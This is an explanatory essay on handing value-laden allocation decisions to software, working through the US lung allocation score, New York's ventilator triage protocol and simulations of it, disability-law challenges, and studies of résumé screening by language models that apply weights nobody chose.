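# Delegating contested allocation decisions to AI: ventilator triage, résumé screening and the autonomy they presuppose

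## What makes an allocation decision value-laden?

An allocation decision determines who receives a scarce good. A hospital with one free ventilator and four patients in respiratory failure faces such a decision, and so does a company with one interview slot left and forty applicants who meet its stated requirements. Both could know every relevant fact, from oxygen levels to exam results, and still not know whom to choose. The decision is value-laden because it also depends on how much each fact should count, and people who weigh competing values differently may choose different candidates.

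Institutions have begun to delegate parts of these decisions to software. Delegation here means letting the output of another agent or system determine or influence the outcome, so it includes programs that only recommend applicants as well as those that reject them outright. Résumé screeners, which score, rank or reject job applicants based on their documents, are widely used, and a computed score orders the American waiting list for donor lungs. Software for ventilator triage, however, exists mainly in proposals and simulations.

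Allocating ventilators and allocating interviews also differ in their stakes and in the duties of those who decide. A patient who does not get the ventilator will probably die, while a rejected applicant loses a chance at a livelihood and can apply elsewhere. Doctors may have minutes to decide, while recruiters usually have weeks. Hospitals in a declared emergency ration under official rules, and American government bodies often have a legal duty to show a rational basis for their decisions. Private firms have no such general duty, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes. Discrimination law aside, a company is often free to decide on poor grounds or on none. The chapter also notes that few people would tolerate an employer who flipped a coin to choose between applicants, so the public seems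 to expect reasons even where the law doesn't require them.

### Facts, weights and a scoring formula

A simple scoring rule separates the factual part of an allocation decision from the evaluative part. Each candidate has a set of attributes (a), each attribute has a weight (w), and the candidate's score is the sum of weight times attribute:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The good goes to the candidate with the highest weighted score. The attributes being scored are matters of fact. A clinician can measure a blood type, and a statistician can predict a patient's chance of surviving the year, though either may be wrong. The weights set how much each attribute matters compared with the others, which can't be determined from a blood test or an employment record.

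The United States allocates donor lungs in almost exactly this way. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees organ allocation, explains the scoring in its *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*, updated in May 2026. Each patient gets a score from 0 to 100 based on eight attributes. The system rates each attribute from 0 to 100 per cent, multiplies the rating by the attribute's weight and adds up the results. Expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one each carry a weight of 23.6 points. Registration before the age of 18 carries 18.9, and "placement efficiency", which rewards a short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's, carries 15. Blood type, antibody sensitisation, height and past organ donation carry 4.7 each.

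The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the allocation policy, set those weights in November 2025, when it voted to raise placement efficiency from 10 points to 15 and reduce the other weights proportionally. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the agency had found that more organs were going to patients outside the official order, and the board hoped shorter distances would reduce this.

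Two invented patients show what such a change can do. They match on everything except urgency and distance. Patient A has an urgency rating of 60 per cent and a distance rating of 40 per cent; patient B has 30 and 100. Under the old weights, A collects 25 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 19 points from these two attributes and B collects 17.5, so A gets the first offer. Under the new weights A has 20.2 and B has 22.1, and B moves ahead. Nothing about either patient has changed. (The board also replaced the scale that turns distance into a rating; the example holds the ratings fixed to isolate the weights.)

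Choosing which attributes to count is a value judgement, and it comes before anyone sets a weight. The lung score includes past organ donation, which has little to do with how much a patient would gain from new lungs, but leaves out whether a patient has small children. Committees in Seattle in the 1960s did count dependants when they allocated scarce dialysis machines (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009, *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*). An employer who marks applicants down for gaps in their work history makes a similar choice, which disadvantages people who left work to care for someone.

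The time horizon of a prediction also matters. The lung score used before 2023 counted predicted survival over one year after a transplant, and the current score counts it over five. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct a lung transplant programme in Tampa, argued in a comment to HRSA that giving heavy weight to long-term survival already disadvantages older patients with fibrotic lung disease, even though they benefit considerably from a transplant.

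Even converting an attribute into a rating can involve a value judgement. A patient expected to survive 247 of the next 365 days gets an urgency rating of 7.6 per cent, whereas a linear scale would have given 32 per cent. The designers chose a curved scale to magnify differences among the patients closest to death, and HRSA acknowledges that "data analysis or value judgements" determine the shape of such scales. This supports Persad and colleagues' claim that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation. Although biology fixes a patient's prognosis, what a hospital should do about it is an ethical question, which the phrase "medical need" tends to hide.

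### Four families of principles

Anyone who sets weights needs to decide what the weights are for. Persad and colleagues group the usual answers into four families, each with two principles. The table pairs their medical examples with the closest equivalents in hiring.

| Core value | Principles | Examples in medicine | Nearest equivalent in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery; first come, first served | Vaccine lotteries; intensive care beds | Drawing lots among qualified applicants; reading applications in order of arrival |
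| Favouring the worst off | Sickest first; youngest first | Donor livers and hearts; flu vaccine plans that put children first | Preference for the long-term unemployed |
| Maximising total benefit | Most lives saved; most life-years saved | Disaster triage | Preference for the highest predicted performance |
| Promoting and rewarding social usefulness | Instrumental value; reciprocity | Early vaccination of vaccine workers; priority for past organ donors | Preference for military veterans |

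Some of the equivalents are loose. A doctor who maximises benefit is trying to help patients, whereas an employer who picks the best predicted performer is mostly trying to help the firm. "Youngest first" hardly carries over, since using it in hiring would break age discrimination law in many countries.

Persad and colleagues call some of the eight principles insufficient and others flawed. An insufficient principle ignores something that matters but can still form part of a larger system. A flawed principle considers something that should not matter, and they would exclude it altogether. A lottery is insufficient. It is hard to corrupt and needs little information, but it gives the same chance to someone who could gain 40 years of life as to someone who could gain four months. First come, first served is flawed in practice because people with money and connections reach the queue sooner.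 They also reject treating the sickest first. They argue that when scarcity is lasting, how ill someone is today is morally arbitrary, and a patient whose liver is failing slowly may end up worse off than the sicker patient whom doctors rescued.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel's complete lives system gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40, who have not yet lived a full life and can form plans that depend on living one. It also considers prognosis, the number of lives saved and, in public health emergencies, usefulness to others, and it uses lotteries to choose between people with nearly equal claims. The three stress that it is a framework, "not an algorithm", so a programmer implementing it would have to supply the numbers it leaves open.

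Many informed people disagree with them. In *Why Kill the Cabin Boy?* (2020), the philosopher John Harris restates a principle from his earlier book *The Value of Life*. Whether we are 17 or 70, he argues, we each have the rest of our life ahead, of unknown length, and suffer the same injustice if someone deliberately cuts it short. On that view, age should carry no weight. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) rules out social usefulness as a criterion for transplants on the ground that all human beings have equal moral worth, yet the American score awards points to past donors, and Persad and colleagues think such donors deserve them. Almost a quarter of the points in the same score are for urgency, which is the basis of the sickest-first principle that Persad and colleagues would exclude.

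### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Better data can settle some of these disputes. Before the lung score came into force, Valapour and colleagues simulated it under several sets of weights. According to Physician's Weekly, deaths on the waiting list in the simulations were 36 to 47 per cent lower than under the older system, and they fell most when distance weighed less and waiting-list survival weighed more. This gives reason to think that the weight on distance affects deaths. But the simulations cannot show how many deaths on the list simpler and cheaper logistics are worth.

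Public comments on the 2025 reweighting contain both factual claims and value judgments. One transplant physician wrote that out-of-sequence allocation was already falling before the change. Others reported that OPTN's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and that early modelling pointed to more waiting-list deaths among high-risk patients. Records and further modelling could confirm or refute these claims. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, objected that the board had traded away equity to solve an operational problem. Even a perfect forecast would not settle that objection, because it concerns which losses are acceptable in return for which gains.

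One way to choose the weights in an allocation score is to treat people's values as data. OPTN (2020) had members of the transplant community compare goals two at a time, such as medical urgency against survival after a transplant, and broke the answers down by demographic group. It also used revealed preference analysis, which infers weights from people's choices, to settle parts of the lung score. These methods give the weights a better basis than one official's hunch, but they do not fully justify them. *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses* (Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, 2024), a review of work on medical AI, repeats the old objection that what people value may differ from what they ought to value. The alternative is to defer to an ethical theory, but that will persuade only those who already find the theory convincing.

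Victor and Bélisle-Pipon expect evidence to help most where people use the same term for different things. For example, a doctor who treats the sickest first uses "worst off" to mean the person closest to death now, while Persad and colleagues use it to mean the person who has had the least life so far. Both sides may still disagree once they see this, but they will understand what they disagree about.

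*Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* (2021) points to wide agreement, among utilitarians and their critics, that in a shortage we should save more lives rather than fewer. Frances Kamm, for instance, argued that tossing a coin to choose between one person and a group would treat the group as if it had only one member. The agreement weakens when other things are unequal. Persad and colleagues cite a choice between one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. Saving the three rescues two more lives but 30 fewer life-years. If the score is a weighted sum of lives and life-years, the options tie when one life counts for as much as 15 life-years, and any higher figure favours the three. No medical finding could show whether the right figure is 12 or 20.

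*Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023) argues that no complete set of weights between health gain and need could be correct. Suppose a formula rates two very different health budgets as exactly equal. Adding something trivial to one of them, such as a device for training short-sighted eyes, would make the formula rank that budget higher. If that seems absurd, the two budgets were never exactly equal, and the weights were more precise than the values behind them. This is a strong argument against treating a narrow margin as proof that one candidate deserves the resource more, but a weaker one against using scores at all. A hospital with one ventilator still has to pick someone, and deciding by a thin margin may be no worse than tossing a coin.

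### Three forms of delegation

If the weights in an allocation decision reflect values, then handing the decision to software raises the practical question of who sets them. The answer depends on how the decision is delegated.

In the oldest form, people write the rule and software applies it. The lung score works like this, and so does a filter that rejects every applicant without a required licence. The rule-writers set the weights, and if they publish the rule, others can inspect and dispute them. But their control is incomplete because policies are often vague, and programmers turning them into code make judgement calls that amount to policy, a danger that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take from the legal scholar Danielle Citron. The rule-writers must also decide in advance what information the software will accept. In one automated assessment of eligibility for a state-provided caregiver,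 the form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for a person whose foot had been amputated.

When a model is trained on past decisions, the training procedure searches for the weights that best reproduce the choices of earlier recruiters or doctors, so the weights reflect those people's good and bad habits. Developers also influence the weights when they select the examples. A close match with past choices doesn't show that the model has learned the reasons behind them. For example, an automated essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may agree with teachers' marks fairly often without checking whether the essay makes sense.

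Some trained models predict an outcome, such as job performance, instead of a past decision. Training then sets the weights to maximise predictive accuracy, and the value judgement shifts to the choice of outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a health system whose algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, and so underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care. Most accounts treat cost as a poor proxy for need, but they note that if the health system wanted to cut costs, the algorithm had the right target for that goal, and the problem was the goal itself.

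The newest form is a language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text, that receives an instruction in ordinary words. The instruction may not specify any weights. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured the weights a model applies in that case. Working at the freelance marketplace Malt, they built 10,800 artificial developer profiles and 16 project briefs, varied each attribute independently, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate the probability of hiring for all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores, though the model may not compute such a sum internally.

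The researchers could therefore infer weights that nobody had written down. Too little experience lowered a profile's score by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and a badly mismatched set of skills by 0.7. Freelancers who asked for more or less than the client's daily rate also lost points, in the case of low rates apparently because the model treated them as a sign of inexperience. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank profiles side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, the weights shifted. This early study tested a single model on profiles tidier than real résumés, and other models may well weigh these factors differently. Still, a client who relied on these scores would turn away cheap freelancers under a policy that no one at the company had chosen.

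## How does ventilator triage become a rule that software can apply?

Before software can ration ventilators, someone has to turn a hospital's priorities into exact instructions. Health officials had done much of this work before anyone thought of automating it. Crisis standards of care are official rules for rationing treatment when there is not enough for every patient who needs it, and several American states wrote them for ventilators because they feared an influenza pandemic. In *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) found that only 26 states had published guidance in the spring of 2020, and that it varied significantly from state to state.

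New York's protocol is useful to examine because other states borrowed from it and researchers have since applied it to real patient records. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) are meant to save the most lives in a severe pandemic. Hospitals may choose whether to follow them, and the Task Force acknowledged that nobody had tried the protocol in a real emergency.

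### New York's protocol, step by step

Everyone in an acute care hospital who needs a ventilator enters the same pool, whether the cause is influenza or a car crash. People who use a ventilator at home or in long-term care enter the pool only if they come to an acute care hospital. The attending doctor examines the patient and passes the data to a triage officer or committee, who decides without meeting the patient.

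The doctor first looks for conditions that cause death almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, such as an unwitnessed cardiac arrest or burns with a predicted survival of 10 per cent or less. The list ends with a catch-all for any other such condition. An earlier draft also excluded patients on kidney dialysis, but the Task Force dropped this because dialysis does not predict imminent death. It also refused to exclude people with do-not-resuscitate orders, since these record what patients want after a cardiac arrest and are little guide to their chance of survival.

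Patients who pass this check get a SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score. The doctor rates the lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst) and adds up the ratings, for a total between 0 and 24. The committee then assigns each patient a colour. Patients with a score of up to 7, or with a single failing organ, are red and come first. Patients with scores from 8 to 11 are yellow and come next. Patients with scores above 11 or an excluding condition are blue and get a ventilator only if one is left over. Green patients can manage without a ventilator.

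If several red patients need the same ventilator, the committee is not allowed to compare them further. It draws lots, except that a child goes before an adult. The Task Force rejected old age as a criterion because it discriminates against the elderly, but accepted youth as a tie-breaker because of a strong public preference for saving children.

Patients receive a ventilator for a trial period. The doctor scores them again after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that, and they normally have to improve to keep the highest priority. By 120 hours, even a patient with a score below 7 falls to blue if the score has not changed since the previous assessment. If a red patient is waiting and no ventilator is free, the committee takes one from a blue patient, or from a yellow patient if there are no blue ones, but never from a red patient. It again chooses by lot.

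| Step | Kind of judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Evaluative | The Task Force chose to make influenza patients compete with everyone else, and to spare people who use ventilators at home |
| Exclusion | Mixed | Doctors can estimate a chance of survival, but medicine cannot show which chance is too small to count |
| SOFA score | Factual | Doctors measure organ function, although the score's designers chose to weight the six systems equally |
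| Priority bands | Mixed | Records show how the death rate rises with the score; someone still has to decide where to cut |
| Tie-breakers | Evaluative | No medical finding favours a child over an adult with the same prospects, or a lottery over a queue |
| Reassessment | Mixed | Evidence can show how long recovery takes, but longer trials help the patient on the ventilator and shut out those waiting |
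| Withdrawal | Evaluative | The facts cannot show whether taking a ventilator away is worse than refusing one |

### One ventilator, three patients

Suppose that one ventilator is free, three patients need it, and none of them will survive without it. C arrived first.

| Patient | Age | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Years left if she survives | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
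| A | 70 | 0.70 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 0.60 | 30 | 18 |

A hospital that gives the ventilator to the patient most likely to survive picks A. One that maximises expected life-years (the chance of survival times the years left) picks B. One that goes by order of arrival picks C, and one that holds a lottery gives each patient a one-in-three chance.

New York's answer depends on the SOFA scores. If all three patients are red, the committee draws lots, although the stated goal is to save the most lives and A has the best chance of living. Over many such cases, the lottery would save 60 of every 100 patients, whereas always choosing the patient with the best chance would save 70. The Task Force defends the lottery on the grounds that the score does not measure risk this finely, so a patient with a score of 5 is not reliably safer than one with a 6.

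European doctors tended to take the opposite view. *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (Joebges and Biller-Andorno, 2020) compared guidelines from six countries and found that none of them favoured a lottery or first come, first served. The Swiss and Austrian guidelines based priority on short-term survival, which favours A. The Italian and German ones allowed doctors to consider longer-term prospects, which could favour B.

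Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, accept both considerations as utilitarian rules of thumb and add a third, how long a patient will need the ventilator. If A needs it for two weeks, B and C need it for one, and more patients are always waiting, the ventilator saves 0.35 lives a week when used for patients like A, 0.50 for patients like B and 0.60 for patients like C, so C now has priority for a reason unrelated to the queue. They also deny that counting life-years is unfair to the old. They use age only as a guide to life expectancy, and would favour an older patient expected to outlive a younger one.

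### From the guideline to working code

To apply a triage protocol, a program needs instructions in advance for cases the rules do not cover, which committee members could talk over as they arose. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had to fill three such gaps when they coded the New York protocol for *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*. The triage chart put scores below 7 in red and scores of 8 to 11 in yellow, but gave no colour for a score of exactly 7. They coded it as red, which matches a footnote elsewhere. For the other two gaps, they classed patients who still scored above 7 after five days on a ventilator as no longer eligible, and those whose scores were low and still falling after a week as yellow.

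The researchers also had to decide how to handle missing data. On about half of the patient-days in their records, one of the six organ ratings was missing, and they followed common practice by treating missing ratings as normal. This can make a patient look healthier than she is. Almost a third of the patients whom the program coloured red at intubation lacked three or more ratings, and only 20 per cent of those survived, about as few as among blue patients. The problem would be worst when patients first arrive at the hospital. *Ventilator Allocation*, a guide from the American College of Emergency Physicians, warns that SOFA scores are unavailable in the emergency department.

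The same team later built a larger platform for comparing protocols. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria they could not turn into code, including New York's catch-all exclusion and a University of California criterion for metastatic cancer with an expected survival of a year or less. Maryland's protocol did not specify how often to reassess patients after the fifth day, so the team chose every two days. A program without the catch-all applies a slightly different rule from the one the Task Force wrote, because it removes a doctor's discretion to add a condition missing from the list.

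None of these studies documents a hospital that let software decide who received a ventilator. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest case, a system at the University of Rochester's hospitals that automated the scoring of patients but left allocation decisions to the hospital. An ethics group worked with the hospital's IT staff to extract every inpatient's data from the electronic records every 30 minutes, including a computed SOFA score, so that the hospital could base its decisions on it.

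Rationing under such protocols has been rare, and people made the documented decisions. Walsh and colleagues mention a single case of ventilator rationing in New York City, in the spring of 2020, which followed the state protocol. When Hurricane Sandy threatened to cut the power at Bellevue Hospital in 2012, a committee adapted the Ontario plan on which New York's is based and chose six intensive care patients to receive electricity from a backup generator.

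### What the protocols would have done

Simulations can show what would have happened if hospitals had rationed ventilators when they did not need to. Every patient in the records got a ventilator, so researchers know who survived with one. They assume that any patient denied one under a protocol would have died.

Herington and colleagues simulated six triage protocols using 3,707 admissions to the Rochester hospitals between April 2020 and May 2021. They paired patients at random and, in the main simulation, gave each pair one ventilator. New York's protocol groups patients into three bands by SOFA score. Maryland's combines SOFA bands with a penalty for severe illness likely to cause death within a year, and Colorado's 2020 version combines them with a measure of other illnesses that also counts age. The other three rank patients by ten-year age band, by exact SOFA score or by lottery.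 When every patient had a ventilator, 72.6 per cent survived.

| Protocol | Survival (%) | Lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients | Life-years saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 39.2 | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 | 3,419 |
| Colorado | 38.9 | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 | 2,681 |
| Exact SOFA score | 38.0 | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 842 |
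| New York | 37.6 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 409 |
| Maryland | 37.1 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 423 |
| Lottery | 36.3 | – | – | – | – | – |

Ranking by age saved the most lives as well as the most life-years, because younger patients in this population were also more likely to survive. Of patients under 25, 93 per cent left hospital alive, compared with 50 per cent of those over 85. In the three-patient example, by contrast, the oldest patient has the best chance of survival. A legislature setting a protocol for thousands of people may therefore not have to choose between saving more lives and saving more life-years, though a doctor with two patients still might.

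The age rule also favoured Black and Hispanic patients, who were younger on average (56 and 53) than White patients (64). It gave ventilators to about 60 per cent of Black patients, 65 per cent of Hispanic patients and 47 per cent of White patients. In earlier simulations, by contrast, protocols had disadvantaged Black patients. Herington and colleagues suspect a local cause, because their region has two large hospital systems and Black and Hispanic patients in poorer health may have gone to the other one.

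They criticise New York's more equal results as "levelling down", making groups equal by holding some back without helping the rest. The exact SOFA score best supports this criticism. For every thousand patients in each group, it saved 25 more Black patients, 34 more Hispanic patients and about one fewer White patient than New York's bands did. The criticism is weaker when the alternative is ranking by age, because that saves about nine fewer White patients per thousand, and someone has to weigh that loss against the gains.

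How much the choice of rule matters depends on the shortage. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, ranking by age instead of using New York's bands saved only 2.9 more lives per thousand. In that case, a hospital might reasonably prefer whichever rule staff can apply correctly and the public will accept.

Herington and colleagues left out reassessment, so their patients kept a ventilator until they recovered or died. Walsh and colleagues included it and got worse results for New York. They took 674 patients who were on ventilators in one New York City hospital system during the 2020 surge, capped the supply at 250 machines, and ran the protocol 10,000 times to average out the lotteries. The shortage lasted about 15 days. The protocol withheld or withdrew a ventilator from an average of 164 patients, roughly a quarter, and about 94 per cent of these were withdrawals.

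In reality, 44.4 per cent of the patients who would have lost their ventilators survived, compared with 34.8 per cent of the new patients who would have received them. The protocol would thus have moved ventilators to people with a lower chance of survival, although the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.06).

Much of this is due to the blue category, which mixes patients close to death with patients who are fairly stable but have stopped improving. The committee draws lots among them all. Nearly half of the patients who lost out had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had either a middling score or a low one that was no longer falling. About 61 per cent of them had survived. When Walsh and colleagues divided the blue category by current SOFA score, so that the sickest lost their ventilators first, the survival rate among patients who lost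 out fell to 25.3 per cent, but the revised rule took or withheld ventilators from about 24 more people.

Researchers found no sign that New York's protocol worsened disparities by age, race or ethnicity. The mean age was 63 among patients who lost out and 64 among those who received a reallocated ventilator. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of both groups. But race was missing from the records of almost a third of the patients, so this is weak evidence that the protocol is fair.

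The 2026 platform extends the comparison to eight strategies, including a lottery, first-come-first-served, and protocols from New York, Maryland, Pennsylvania, California and Saskatchewan. Walsh and colleagues ran each strategy 10,000 times on the records of 2,365 patients. They have published the method but left the survival figures for a separate paper, so the published work does not yet show which strategy saves the most people.

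### How well does SOFA predict death?

SOFA predicts death only roughly. In the Rochester records, each extra point lowered the odds of survival by about 10 per cent after adjustment for other factors. Grouping the scores into New York's bands loses most of this information. About 86 per cent of patients scored between 1 and 7, which put them in the red band, and 76 per cent of them survived. The survival rate was 56 per cent in the middle band and 48 per cent in the highest-scoring band, so nearly half of the patients the protocol would be first to turn away survived when they had a ventilator.

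Survival among the New York City patients fell similarly, from 40 per cent for red to 31 per cent for yellow and 22 per cent for blue, but only the difference between red and blue was statistically significant. Changes in the score may not predict survival any better. Walsh and colleagues cite a study of 103 critically ill COVID-19 patients in which the change over the first 48 hours did not predict survival, and New York's first reassessment relies on that change. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law knew of earlier doubts about SOFA and kept it until someone developed a better tool.

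The score's errors can differ by race even if the average scores do not. If Black patients with a score of 9 survive more often than White patients with a 9, a rule based on the score ranks the Black patients too low. The kidney rating has drawn particular suspicion because it relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Colorado modified its SOFA score in 2021 to reduce a racial bias attributed to this rating.

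Herington and colleagues found no such bias in Rochester. Race did not significantly predict survival after they accounted for SOFA score, age and other illnesses. White patients also had slightly higher scores at intubation than Black and Hispanic patients. But the sample included only 577 admissions of Black patients and 152 of Hispanic patients, and it has the same problem that some patients may have gone to the other hospital system. Hospitals elsewhere therefore still have reason to run the check on their own records.

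### What would machine learning change?

A model trained on patient records could probably predict survival better than six equally weighted organ ratings. It could use more of the record and be trained on patients with the current disease, whereas SOFA dates from the 1990s and was designed for sepsis. Better predictions would sometimes change who gets the ventilator. If a new model raised C's estimated chance of survival from 0.60 to 0.75, a hospital that chooses the patient most likely to survive would switch from A to C. A hospital that maximises life-years would still choose B, because C's expected life-years would rise to only 22.5. The improved estimate gives a hospital no reason to prefer one of these rules to the other.

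Machine learning can also produce the allocation rule itself. Developers simulate a hospital, have a program try many rules in it, and keep the rule that scores best on an objective function, a formula that defines success. Herington and colleagues cite the example of Kim and colleagues (2021), who trained a model to prioritise critical care beds using simulated demand from COVID-19 patients. That study did not assess the published triage protocols, so it does not show whether a learned rule would perform better than New York's or Colorado's.

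The three patients show how much depends on the objective function. Suppose that it combines lives and life-years, as in the earlier choice between one 20-year-old and three 70-year-olds. Let p be the chance of survival, y the years a survivor can expect, and L the number of life-years that one life counts for:

score = p × (L + y)

When L is zero, the formula counts only life-years, and as L grows it comes closer to counting only survival. B ranks first when L is below 70, C when it is between 70 and 110, and A when it is above 110. C is neither the most likely to survive nor the one with the most to gain. A program can find the best rule for any value of L, but someone has to choose the value first.

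A learned rule would also depend on the assumptions of the simulation used to train it. Most simulations assume that every patient without a ventilator dies. Walsh and colleagues test this assumption by having patients who are refused a ventilator, but who survived in reality, die in only 70 or 90 per cent of runs. A program trained to assume that every refused patient dies would overestimate the harm of refusing someone, and might distribute ventilators differently from one trained with a lower death rate.

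### Disability and the law

A protocol that never mentions disability can still lower disabled patients' priority. In an April 2020 letter, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2020) argued that the state's protocol would disqualify many disabled patients simply because they had underlying conditions that can intensify symptoms and slow recovery. It said this violated the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the main federal laws against disability discrimination. Slow recovery matters in the time trials because a patient who improves too slowly can lose the ventilator.

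The score has a similar effect on people who use a ventilator every day. They can be given the worst lung rating, 4, before any new illness, which leaves 3 points across all their other organs before they drop out of the red band. The Task Force noticed this and considered it acceptable, since such a patient could still qualify for the highest priority.

Other state plans went further and told hospitals not to offer ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities or with moderate to severe dementia. In March 2020 the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services responded that hospitals must not deny care based on stereotypes or "assessments of quality of life". According to Walsh and colleagues, the office issued further guidance in 2022, after which several states revised their protocols. They add that rules based on existing illnesses remain open to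 challenge, especially if they don't rely on an individual prediction of whether the patient will survive to leave hospital.

One response is to abolish exclusions. San Mateo County Health's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* ranks every patient who would ordinarily be eligible for critical care. This removes the automatic refusal, but the ranking can have much the same effect. For example, in the Pennsylvania protocol, a severe existing illness adds four points to a patient's triage score, as many as the worst possible organ failure.

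Savulescu and colleagues consider how to do the most good. If a hospital ignores a disability that actually lowers a patient's chance of survival, another patient who would have benefited more may die. But a general ban on discrimination may still do more good overall than judging each case separately. Machine learning might supply individual predictions, which would meet part of the legal objection. These predictions would not help if disabled patients in the training records had died more often because doctors treated them less aggressively, since the model would then predict poor survival for future disabled patients too.

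In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by people with disabilities that no law protected them if doctors had to ration intensive care. It held that parliament had violated the constitutional ban on disability discrimination by failing to act. It accepted the chance of surviving the current illness as a criterion, but saw a risk that doctors would treat disability itself as a sign of poor prospects.

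Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that made current, short-term probability of survival the deciding criterion. The law also forbade doctors to withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another with better chances, which would have ruled out the withdrawals in New York's protocol. Doctors challenged the law, and in 2025 the Court declared its triage provisions void. It found that they interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had lacked the power to enact them.

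## How does software screen résumés, and whom does it favour?

Unlike ventilator triage software, résumé screeners have been in use for years, but it is uncertain how many employers rely on them. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that roughly 90 per cent of employers "allegedly" filter or rank candidates with AI tools, citing articles from the World Economic Forum and the *New York Times*. It is unclear from this figure what the tools do or whether they can reject anyone. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many small companies and government agencies use general-purpose language models without adapting them, but business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to find.

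Broader surveys of AI use do little to show how common it is in hiring. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88 per cent of respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one business function, but that function could be marketing or accounting rather than hiring.

### One application from upload to shortlist

Suppose Ines applies for a job as a backend developer, building the parts of a website that visitors don't see. The employer requires three years of experience, automated testing and SQL, a language for querying databases. It prefers applicants who also know Docker, a tool for packaging software. Ines worked for 20 months, took 14 months off to care for her father, and has since worked for another 18.

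Ines's résumé first reaches an applicant tracking system, the program the employer uses to collect and manage applications. The system parses the document by extracting its text and sorting it into fields such as job title, dates and skills. If Ines used a two-column layout, the lines may come out in the wrong order and a skill may go missing. Someone has to decide how the system treats missing data. The triage simulations treated a missing organ rating as normal, which favoured the patient. A résumé screener that assumes an applicant lacks any skill missing from the data does the opposite, so the software's reading errors count against applicants.

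Knock-out questions come next, and they disqualify anyone who gives the wrong answer. They may ask whether an applicant has the right to work in the country, holds a licence or has enough experience. Unlike a weighted score, a knock-out question doesn't let strength in one attribute make up for weakness in another. This makes sense for a nurse's licence, which the law requires, but it is harder to defend for three years of experience, which is only a rough sign of skill.

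Whether Ines passes this stage depends on how the programmer set the software to treat her career break. If it adds up the months she worked, she has 38 and passes. If it counts only her current stretch of unbroken work, she has 18 and fails. If it measures from her first day of work to today, she has 52.

The software then compares the remaining applications with the job. Simple matching programs count the words that a résumé shares with the advertisement. Other programs learn from data, which requires the employer to decide what counts as a good hire: someone who resembles past hires, earns high ratings from managers, sells the most or stays the longest.

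In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Engineers had trained it on ten years of applicants' résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers corrected for particular words but could not be sure that the program would not find other stand-ins for gender. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so the case shows what a model can learn from biased records rather than what happened to applicants.

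A language model doesn't need hiring records from the employer, but it may weigh the hiring criteria in its own way, as it did in the experiment with freelancers at Malt. Roy and colleagues found the same with ordinary job requirements. They tested four models on 14 jobs and checked whether the qualifications that the employer listed as required all had the same effect on the score. The effects differed in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model.

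The system ranks the applicants and applies a cut-off, which may be a minimum score or the number of people the recruiter has time to interview. A low cut-off wastes interviews on weak candidates, which mostly hurts the employer. Raising the cut-off turns away more good candidates, who bear much of the harm.

The right cut-off score also depends on the model. Roy and colleagues had each model score résumés from 0 to 100 and separately recommend whether to shortlist them. The cut-off that best reproduced the model's own recommendations was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An applicant with 60 points would be shortlisted under the first two cut-offs but not the third. An employer that switched models but kept the old cut-off could therefore raise or lower its standards without noticing.

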